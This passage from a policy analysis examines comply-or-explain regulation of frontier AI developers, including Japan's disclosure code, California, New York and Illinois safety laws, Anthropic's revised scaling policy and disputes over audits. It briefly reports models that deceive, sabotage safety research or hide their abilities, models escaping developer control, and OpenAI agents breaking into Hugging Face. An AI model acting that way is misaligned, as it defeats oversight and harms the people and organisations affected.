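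Newspaper publishers wanted a stronger rule. The Japan News' *Japan News Media Group Submits Opinion on Draft of Code* (2026) reports that their association called the December draft "an important step forward" but doubted that companies would follow a code without penalties. The association urged the government to press influential foreign companies in particular, and to consider legislation promptly if nothing improved. Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, was blunter about the August version, saying in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) that the government had gutted the rules and left rights holders unprotected. After the code's adoption, Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026) also reported public scepticism about a non-binding code.

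These complaints are compatible. Principles 2 and 3 call for something unusual and possibly expensive, as the companies say, but the publishers are right that the code doesn't compel anyone to provide it.

### The filings of 26 October

The Cabinet Office began accepting forms on 26 October 2026, and five companies filed that day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina language models. Akinai summarises the positions that three of them took on questions about individual web addresses.

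| Company | Answers questions under Principles 2 and 3? | How specific is the reason? | Alternative measure | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No | Technical, but many developers could use it | A control that lets websites opt out of training | None |
| ABEJA | No | Specific to its own records | Part of its training data is public | None |
| SB Intuitions | Yes, within limits | Not needed, though it reserves some discretion | Not needed | A guide to response times |

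**Google** said that disclosure by individual web address did not reflect current technical realities. It argued that a foundation model (a large general model on which others build products) is not a database, so it does not store the original pages or their addresses. Google also said that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular address in training, and that disclosure might reveal trade secrets or safety-related information.

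The first reason is irrelevant because Principle 2 concerns the data used in training. A developer would look for the answer in its records of that data, so it doesn't matter whether the finished model has stored the illustrator's address.

Google's second reason matters more, and it can mean two things. If Google has suitable records but no tool to search them, it lacks a system and should say when it will have one. If its records cannot support a reliable answer, that could count as technical impossibility, as long as Google gives adequate grounds. A reliable answer might be hard to give, because a developer can collect a page and then filter it out before training, so a record of the visit would not prove that the page was used. But the code's own example is an easier question, which is whether a website was within the crawler's range. Google gave no date for a system, and the Cabinet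 Office will not rule on which reading is correct.

The third reason relies on the exemption for sensitive information. One answer to one illustrator would reveal very little, and she would have promised to use it only for her stated purpose. Thousands of answers might allow a competitor to reconstruct much of Google's data collection, but the code lets companies cap the number of requests. Google would have a stronger case if it explained why a cap would not be enough.

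Google publishes a list of its crawlers, and its Google-Extended control lets website owners choose whether Google may use their content for purposes such as training. These measures can protect the illustrator's future work, but they do not show her what happened to her earlier drawings, so they are only a partial substitute for complying with Principle 2.

**ABEJA** gave a much shorter explanation. It will not answer such questions because it does not have the addresses its training data came from. It added that part of the data is public and that people can search it themselves.

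This is more specific than Google's answer, despite its length, because it makes a definite factual claim. Outsiders can't easily verify the claim, but a court could test it. ABEJA was also candid in choosing to explain, which saved people from having to ask. Principle 2 covers only information that a company can easily look up, so ABEJA might instead have declared compliance and then told each person who asked that it had no record.

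ABEJA's reason also points to a weakness in the code. A company that keeps no records has a good explanation for not answering, so the code can reward poor record-keeping. Principle 1 partly counters this by asking companies to report whether they keep training logs for a certain period. ABEJA could have improved its explanation by saying whether it will record addresses for its next model. Furukawa had opposed Principles 2 and 3 before the code existed, and the filing does not show whether ABEJA would answer questions if it had the records.

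**SB Intuitions** accepted both principles for models including its Sarashina3 series. It will say whether an address was in its data or among the sources it collected from, as far as it judges reasonable given the records it has kept. It has published an online request form and a policy on the scope and expected timing of its answers.

That promise leaves the company a lot of discretion. If it judged few answers to be reasonable, rights holders would learn little more from SB Intuitions than from Google. The code covers this case by calling for a further explanation from any company that accepts a principle but barely applies it, for example because of restrictions in its terms of service. But somebody would first have to notice the problem, and the code does not call for companies to publish how many requests they receive or answer.

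### What five filings can show

The filings already allow some comparison between developers. Google says it has no reliable mechanism for answering a question that SB Intuitions has offered to answer. This doesn't show that Google could answer it too, because SB Intuitions has promised only reasonable answers and Google may have far more data to search. But a journalist or a judge can now ask Google why its position differs.

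They also show what the duty to explain adds to a duty to publish. Under Principle 1 alone, Google could have described its data and crawlers without mentioning that it would refuse questions about individual addresses. Because of Principles 2 and 3, Google has put its refusal and its reasons on record before any dispute. The illustrator therefore knows not to wait for an answer from Google and can seek a court order for documents, a route the code mentions.

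However, Google and ABEJA both declined the one part of the code that would have let outsiders question them, which the code allows if they explain why. It is unknown whether declining has any consequences for them. The publishers' opinion dates from January, nine months before the first filings.

Three companies' answers are too few to establish a compliance rate or the typical quality of explanations. Companies that file on the first day may also be better prepared or more cooperative than those that file later. Google was the only frontier developer among the five. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were not on the Cabinet Office's list when it was updated on 27 October, although the office warned that new filings might take time to appear.

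The government has kept open the possibility of a stronger rule. The code allows for "appropriate measures", including a revision, depending on how companies respond and what other countries do. Three days before filing began, the digital minister said the government would follow up on the filings and update the code as needed. The code sets no number of refusals that would trigger such measures, and the minister has not given one.

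The first yearly updates should come around October 2027. By then, Google could have given a date or better technical grounds, ABEJA could have started keeping addresses for new models, and people who sent questions to SB Intuitions will know whether they have gotten useful answers.

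## What do US state laws require when developers depart from a standard?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law under which a frontier developer writes its own safety standard and can be fined for breaking it. Unlike Japan's code, which lets a developer decline a provision by giving a reason, these laws do not excuse a breach for a good reason. A developer that no longer wants to follow one of its own provisions therefore has to rewrite it.

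### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies mainly to "large frontier developers". *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had group revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

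The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses what to promise on each topic. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the part on outside assessors a "self-described policy commitment". A developer could presumably satisfy it by writing that it consults outsiders whenever its staff think this would help.

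Under the first topic, the developer must describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It need not address each provision of a standard or explain why it rejects any of them. If an international standard recommended a month of outside testing, a developer that did none could write that it regularly reviews international standards and adopts those that suit its models. Under comply or explain, as under the EU's code, it would have to justify omitting the testing.

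The promises in a developer's published framework are legally binding (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Only the state Attorney General can seek a penalty for breaking them, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size is about fifteen times as high.

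With each new model, a large developer must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. The report does not have to say what the developer left undone. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so a developer that broke its framework takes a legal risk if it claims to have followed it.

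### The duty to justify a change

SB 53 contains a duty to explain. A large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define a material modification. The law also sets no criteria for an adequate justification and does not assign any official to accept or reject one.

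This duty differs from comply or explain because the developer can change the framework it is measured against. A British company whose founder is both chair and chief executive must explain the double role every year until it ends. A Californian developer that deletes its promise of outside testing in 2026 has to explain the deletion only once, and in 2027 it can truthfully report that it follows its framework in full.

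A developer that finds a promise in its framework inconvenient can keep the promise, break it and risk a penalty, or amend the framework and write a justification. Amending may bring bad publicity, but it removes the risk of that penalty, so a developer that plans ahead has little reason to break the promise openly.

It is less clear whether a change takes effect when the developer decides on it or when it publishes it, because the text supports both readings. Suppose a developer drops the testing promise in a private decision on 1 June, releases its model on 2 June and publishes the new framework on 30 June, within the 30-day deadline. The Attorney General could argue that the published version still bound the company on 2 June. The company could reply that the deadline only makes sense if a change can take effect before it is published.

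The law also makes vague promises safer than precise ones. A developer that promises "at least 20 working days of outside testing" breaks its framework if it allows 19, while one that promises "appropriate outside input" can hardly break it. The legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but it standardised only the topics that developers must cover.

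Still, SB 53 is stronger than the voluntary system it replaced, in which a developer could ignore its own framework without any specific penalty. A developer must now either follow its framework or publish a weaker one, which employees, customers and journalists can compare with the earlier version.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty to justify a material change within 30 days. The main difference on this point is that a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, which makes vague promises somewhat riskier. The act also lets the state issue rules, which officials could perhaps use to settle how much detail is enough.

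Illinois copied the duty too, but its law also requires independent audits. Neither of the other two states requires them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who writes the benchmark | The developer | The developer | The developer |
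| Justification for a material change | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Independent check on compliance | None required | None required | Yearly audit |
| Published explanation of a breach | None required | None required | In the auditor's report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

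Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and to describe any material deviation, with an explanation and its rationale. The audit checks compliance with the framework, among other requirements, so the report should cover failures to follow the framework as well as missing documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of it, and may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details.

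This comes closer to comply or explain than anything in the other two laws, because readers will learn about a departure and the reason for it in the same document. The explanation also comes from an auditor who has seen the evidence, whereas a British company writes its own. But explaining a breach doesn't excuse it, and the developer can still be penalized. The developer also writes the framework it is audited against, so an auditor may find full compliance with a framework that requires very little.

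The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on the premises and limit its notes. No one knows yet whether these rules will produce candid reports, because the duty to hire an auditor doesn't begin until 2028. The British precedent is discouraging, since Shrives and Brennan found no auditor raising a concern.

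### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety framework it first published in 2023. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

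One reason Anthropic gave was that if it stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also wrote that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company probably could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

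Outsiders could compare the old and new policies to see exactly which promise Anthropic had removed, and could argue about the reasons, but they could not tell how close Anthropic was to having to pause under the old policy. The change looks like an escape from a promise it would soon have had to keep if Anthropic expected to reach that point within months, and more like an honest correction if that point was years away.

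The argument about competitors is also hard to judge, because every developer can use it. When one AI developer lowers its standard because others might overtake it, the others can cite that decision when they lower theirs, so the standards could all fall even if each justification is sincere. A British company that keeps a founder in two jobs does not give its rivals a better reason to do the same.

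SB 53 may not have applied to the change. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, and had described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance document counts as its framework under the law, Anthropic could drop the pledge without giving the state or the public a reason, and breaking the pledge would not by itself have brought a penalty. Anthropic did publish its reasons. Other developers could also keep their most ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't cover.

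Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the new policy. Even if SB 53 applied, California could not have made Anthropic restore the old pledge just because the state found the company's reasons for the change weak.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Earlier the same month, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, this was the first launch the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and applied the label as a precaution.

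The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then broken the framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

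OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

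Critics disputed both OpenAI's reading of the wording and its factual claims. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

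OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model might be dangerous in cybersecurity without proof that it was, but assumed that the autonomy safeguards were unnecessary without a conclusive test. There may be a good reason, such as stronger results on the substitute tests for autonomy, but outsiders could not repeat the experts' internal judgement.

They could establish the rest from public documents. OpenAI had classed the model as High, considered the safeguards unnecessary, and explained its reading of the framework at release. Under a comply or explain rule, OpenAI could have conceded that it had departed from the provision and argued that the model was safe without it. Under SB 53, by conceding this OpenAI would admit a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer with a sensible reason for departing from its framework therefore still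 has a motive to deny doing so, and the public then argues about what the framework's wording means instead of whether the model was safe.

SB 53 protects a developer's statement about compliance if it is made in good faith and is reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. So if a judge read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project did, OpenAI could be liable for not following it even if it hadn't misled anyone. The judge could take the framework's ambiguity into account when setting the penalty.

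The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would enforce the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. So outsiders could not tell whether the state had accepted OpenAI's interpretation, was still examining it, or had never examined it. An employee responsible for managing these risks could give the Attorney General better evidence, and SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation. However, their reports are exempt from public records requests.

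The question came up again in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported doubts about whether OpenAI was complying with the same safeguard. The report doesn't prove that the February release broke the framework, but it makes the lack of any published ruling matter more, because developers still don't know how the state reads a framework with unclear wording.

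### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel or restrict speech, including speech by companies. A company could therefore argue that a state violates the First Amendment by forcing it to justify its safety policy. The court in the Nasdaq case did not decide this question.

Whether a disclosure law survives a challenge depends largely on which test a court applies. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, as long as the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. If a court applies strict scrutiny instead, the state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws survive. A duty to explain is more exposed to challenge than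 a duty to publish facts such as a model's release date, because a developer's reason for weakening a safeguard is at least partly an opinion.

Companies have won several cases about compelled reports. The SEC required firms to investigate whether minerals in their products had funded war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Firms that could not rule this out had to say their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the required statement in 2014 and again in 2015, objecting that it made a company "confess blood on its hands", but left the rest of the reporting duty in place. Judge Sri Srinivasan, dissenting, thought the statement was factual information investors could use.

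Two later decisions matter more for SB 53 because they come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court ruled against a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because the law probably compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled against a requirement that companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. Companies had to give these assessments to the state Attorney General on request, so keeping an explanation confidential does not remove the objection to compelled speech.

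Courts have disagreed about whether states can require companies to explain their decisions. Florida required social media platforms to send users a "thorough rationale" whenever they removed a post, and the Eleventh Circuit held in 2022 that this was probably too burdensome. Months later, the Fifth Circuit upheld a similar duty in Texas, in an opinion by Judge Oldham, who later wrote the Nasdaq ruling. The Supreme Court set both judgments aside in 2024 and told the lower courts to analyse the laws again.

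California's climate law SB 261, which companies have challenged, is also a true comply or explain rule. It requires large companies to report their climate-related financial risks against an outside framework and explain any gaps in detail. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended the law while it considered an appeal. In its order, the court gave no reasons and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

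Supporters of a duty to explain can answer that American law has contained such duties for decades. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and a financial expert on its audit committee, and must explain why if it lacks either. If it were always unconstitutional to require companies to give reasons, these rules would be unconstitutional too. Companies can reply that courts give the government more leeway to regulate securities than other fields.

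A second answer is that the subject matter differs. The two Ninth Circuit cases involved laws that pressed companies to take positions on what other people may say or see online. Protecting a model's files from theft, or checking whether it can escape its developer's control, has little to do with anyone's opinions. This argument is strong for security measures but weaker for safeguards that stop a model from answering certain questions, because developers could compare such safeguards to a platform's decisions about which posts to allow.

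SB 53 also lets a developer choose its own words. The developer does not have to criticise itself, as the mineral rule in effect required, and must justify only changes to its own policy. A law that made a developer explain every departure from a benchmark it had never accepted would be harder to defend constitutionally, particularly if the benchmark covered disputed questions. A state may find it easier to defend a stricter rule requiring outside tests before release, since that regulates what a company does rather than what it says.

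The federal government may bring such a challenge itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the California and New York laws could be prime targets. The order also calls for a list of state laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

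If a court struck down only the duty to justify changes to a framework, the rest of SB 53 would remain in force, because the legislature made its provisions severable. Developers would still have to publish and follow their frameworks but could weaken them without giving a reason.

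## Do the conditions for comply or explain hold for frontier AI?

Even if American courts accept a duty to explain, the duty will change developers' behavior only under certain conditions. Some of these conditions hold fairly well for British listed companies, but frontier AI developers work in a very different setting.

| Condition | British listed company | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
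| Benchmark | Board practices that companies have used for decades | Safety practices that are a few years old at most |
| Audience | Shareholders who elect the directors | Founders, business partners, some public shareholders and, in the EU, a regulator |
| Verification | Some key facts are public, such as who chairs the board | Most of the evidence is confidential and technical |
| Comparison | Hundreds of companies | About a dozen |
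| Timing | Yearly reports, and a board can reverse most mistakes | New models may come weeks apart, and some harms are permanent |

### Few explicit proposals

Few authors have proposed or rejected comply or explain by name for frontier developers. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) applies the principle to autonomous AI systems rather than to the companies that build them. It suggests that a machine could depart from a rule if it gave its reasons, and that many dilemmas in the science-fiction "Three Laws of Robotics" would then disappear.

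Most proposals for frontier developers are either less demanding or more demanding than comply or explain. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* favours plain disclosure, under which a developer publishes its own safety framework, with sensitive details removed, and certifies that it is following the framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants something nearer to a mandate. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a "rules-based and enforceable" federal law with safety standards that developers don't set alone. A later blueprint (ARI, 2026) would require every published framework to meet federal minimum standards.

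*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) would have every developer produce a safety case, whether or not it follows standard practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The proposal resembles Becht's idea of dropping "comply" and asking all companies to explain their governance, but a safety case must reach a conclusion about safety as well as describe arrangements.

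### Are safety practices settled enough?

Readers learn something from a departure only if a careful developer would normally follow the provision. There is a good deal of agreement on the broad topics. Most developers' frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced hacking and autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A framework that left out biological weapons would therefore stand out. Only a minority cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation, so readers learn much less about a developer from an omission there. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes the EU's code as the world's first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into something more usable.

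There is much less agreement on how to measure a risk and how much of it to accept. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation and found that its least developed parts were the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions to assess developers, although everything else depended on them. A sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues defines an unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Anyone can check whether a board chair has served for more than nine years, but no test of a new AI model can directly measure a chance that small. Two developers could both claim in good faith to be below the threshold after doing very different amounts of work.

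There is still a case for imposing the duty early. Companies were able to adopt the Cadbury code before two of its provisions were ready. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing what developers do than at writing detailed rules for them, and explanations would give regulators something to assess. A rough public benchmark is also better than a hidden one, because developers cannot comply with hidden criteria or explain why they departed from them. ARI complained in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified.

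The history of safety cases suggests a more serious objection, which concerns the developers that comply. In industries such as energy and transport, safety once meant following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push firms to assess their systems as a whole, and safety cases emerged as an alternative. A developer that follows every provision of an immature AI code could also fail to assess its system as a whole, yet under comply or explain it would not have to give reasons. A developer with an unusual method would have to, even though its method may be safer.

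Critics say safety cases create false confidence because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

The benchmark is settled enough for provisions about what a developer did, such as whether outsiders tested the model, but not yet for provisions about how much danger is acceptable. Explanations could help settle it if the code's drafters read them.

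### Would investors punish a bad reason?

British shareholders can vote out a board that explains itself badly, but shareholders in AI developers often can't. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, elects four of the seven directors, and public shareholders cannot outvote either the Trust or the founders.

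Mark Zuckerberg also has extra voting rights at Meta. Such arrangements are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has been listed for many years. OpenAI is still private. Its president said in November that it would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company now plans to list in the first half of that year.

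Small investors are unlikely to lead a challenge. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for them. The offering was about 7% of the company, so small investors together received at most about 1.5% of the company.

Some of the larger investors have a reason to want faster growth. Six technology companies bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, and four of them (AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia and TSMC) design or make chips, so they benefit when AI developers buy more computing power. A long pause for safety would also be very expensive, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, while its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

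The analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard voluntary safety policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing firms that fund training leave developers little choice but to maximise profit. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites this prediction in its account of how Anthropic changed its policy. If Hermle and Leicht are right, investors are a cause of departures from those policies, so they can hardly be expected to police them.

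Even an investor who reads every explanation may approve a dangerous departure, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose skipping a test brings a launch forward and earns a developer's shareholders $3 billion, but adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The average damage is $10 billion. The company is worth $2 trillion, and its shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so their average loss is $2 billion, which is $1 billion less than they gain by skipping the test.

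The best reply is that many large investors own small stakes across the whole market. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of this developer and 1% of every other company, and half of the damage would fall on those other companies. The fund's share of the gain is $30 million. Its average loss is $20 million on the developer and $50 million on the rest, so it should oppose the departure. Index funds are in much the same position. But the value of a portfolio doesn't reflect deaths, and a fund that objects still can't outvote the founders.

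Lawsuits could make shareholders pay for more of the damage. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But developers disclose too little about their safety measures and testing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that this makes it hard to establish who is liable when harm occurs.

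Anthropic's first day of trading shows how hard it is to infer investors' views from a share price. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' interests against responsible AI development. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might mark the shares down for this reason. On the first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, which could mean that investors value caution or that they don't expect it to cost them much.

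Anthropic's trust is a more promising audience for explanations than the company's public shareholders. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a July 2026 essay, considered what could stop Anthropic's next training run. It dismissed the company's own policy, customers, computing partners and public shareholders, but left the trust as a possibility, depending on the terms of the listing. Those terms let the trust choose a majority of the board, which could read confidential explanations and act on them. The trust has yet to show publicly that it would use this power against the founders' wishes, and it oversees only one developer.

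Investors therefore don't meet this condition well when the risk falls on outsiders. The EU's AI Office is a better audience because its job is to protect the public and it can ask questions, but it is understaffed.

### Can outsiders check the explanation?

Suppose a developer doesn't use the protections against theft that a code recommends, and explains that its own are equally good. Publishing the details would help thieves, but without them the public can't check the claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone cannot show how far to trust a developer, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public reports also rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

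*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) shows how little outsiders can establish from public documents. It scored 16 companies on eight promises made to the White House in 2023, using only what each company had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83.3%. On protecting the files that make up a model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company could score zero because its security was poor or because it had not disclosed its excellent security. Similarly, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that it often remains unclear whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

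Other industries deal with confidential evidence by letting a trusted outsider see it. Companies already open their books to financial auditors and hire security testers to try to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose similar audits for frontier AI. Auditors would have access to staff, model internals, training processes and records of decisions. They would check whether a developer's claims are true and judge its practices against outside standards.

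In the theft example, an auditor could check who has copied the files, interview the engineers and commission a trial break-in. It could then publish its conclusion without the details and give the full report to the developer's board and sometimes to a regulator. An auditor could also expose a false claim of compliance, which nobody can do by grading explanations.

Deeper audits provide more assurance, and Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels. At the first, roughly the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out a significant deception only at the fourth level. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally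 feasible, so a developer determined to mislead its auditor might still succeed.

Auditors' independence is also a problem, because developers can currently strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers, and researchers to look urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also suggest a non-profit body to audit the auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so stand to gain from more auditing. Their admission that the deepest audits are not currently feasible is more credible for that reason.

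Some explanations would remain hard to judge even after a perfect audit. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran three tests and report the results, but experts who have seen the same evidence may still disagree about whether those tests were enough to justify the release. The public can currently check few technical explanations. Good audits would make the factual ones checkable, and the remaining disputes would be about judgement.

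### Comparing a dozen companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety policies. In a group that small, each departure is easy to notice. Researchers took years to find the patterns in hundreds of British annual reports, but one journalist could follow a dozen developers. If eleven let outsiders test their models before release, the twelfth would need a reason for refusing that didn't apply to the others.

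The same small group can also lower its own standard. The 11 companies that scored zero for disclosing how they protect their models would have seemed normal when compared with each other. Developers also cite their rivals as a reason to do less. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) notes that Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. When Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

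An outside benchmark limits this drift because it stays the same however many developers depart from it, so all 11 companies would still have had to report a departure. The EU's code goes further on outside testing, because it lets developers skip it for only two reasons, and a rival's behaviour is not one of them.

With only a dozen frontier developers, departures from the benchmark are easy to notice, which is a real advantage over corporate governance. But the small number also makes it harder for drafters to use those departures to improve the benchmark. In British corporate governance, drafters could change the provision on who sits on the pay committee after many companies had refused to follow it. If three frontier developers reject a provision on testing, the drafters can't easily tell whether it is badly written or whether those three want to launch sooner.

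### Yearly reports and permanent harm

A yearly report is too slow for AI. If a developer releases a model every six weeks, the report may explain a decision about a model that has since had eight successors. Developers also keep changing a model and the software around it after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance at regular intervals, start a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the rest continuously.

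An explanation can also expire under a stated condition. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for the improvement they would expect from a year of better prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The EU's code and California's law already tie reports to individual models, so developers can solve the problem of speed, though with some extra paperwork.

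Permanent harm is much harder to deal with, because comply or explain relies on correcting problems after they happen. A founder who holds two jobs at a company can give one up with little lasting damage. But a developer can't recall copies of a model's files once it has published them or a thief has stolen them. If people die because a developer skipped a test, rejecting its explanation afterwards won't repair the harm.

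Developers could explain themselves before a large training run begins. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) considers what they could tell the public at that stage, and what they could tell only trusted bodies such as their home governments. Its list includes the expected start and end dates of training. Such notice would give governments time to prepare, but it can't include much evidence about safety because the model has not been trained yet and so can't be tested.

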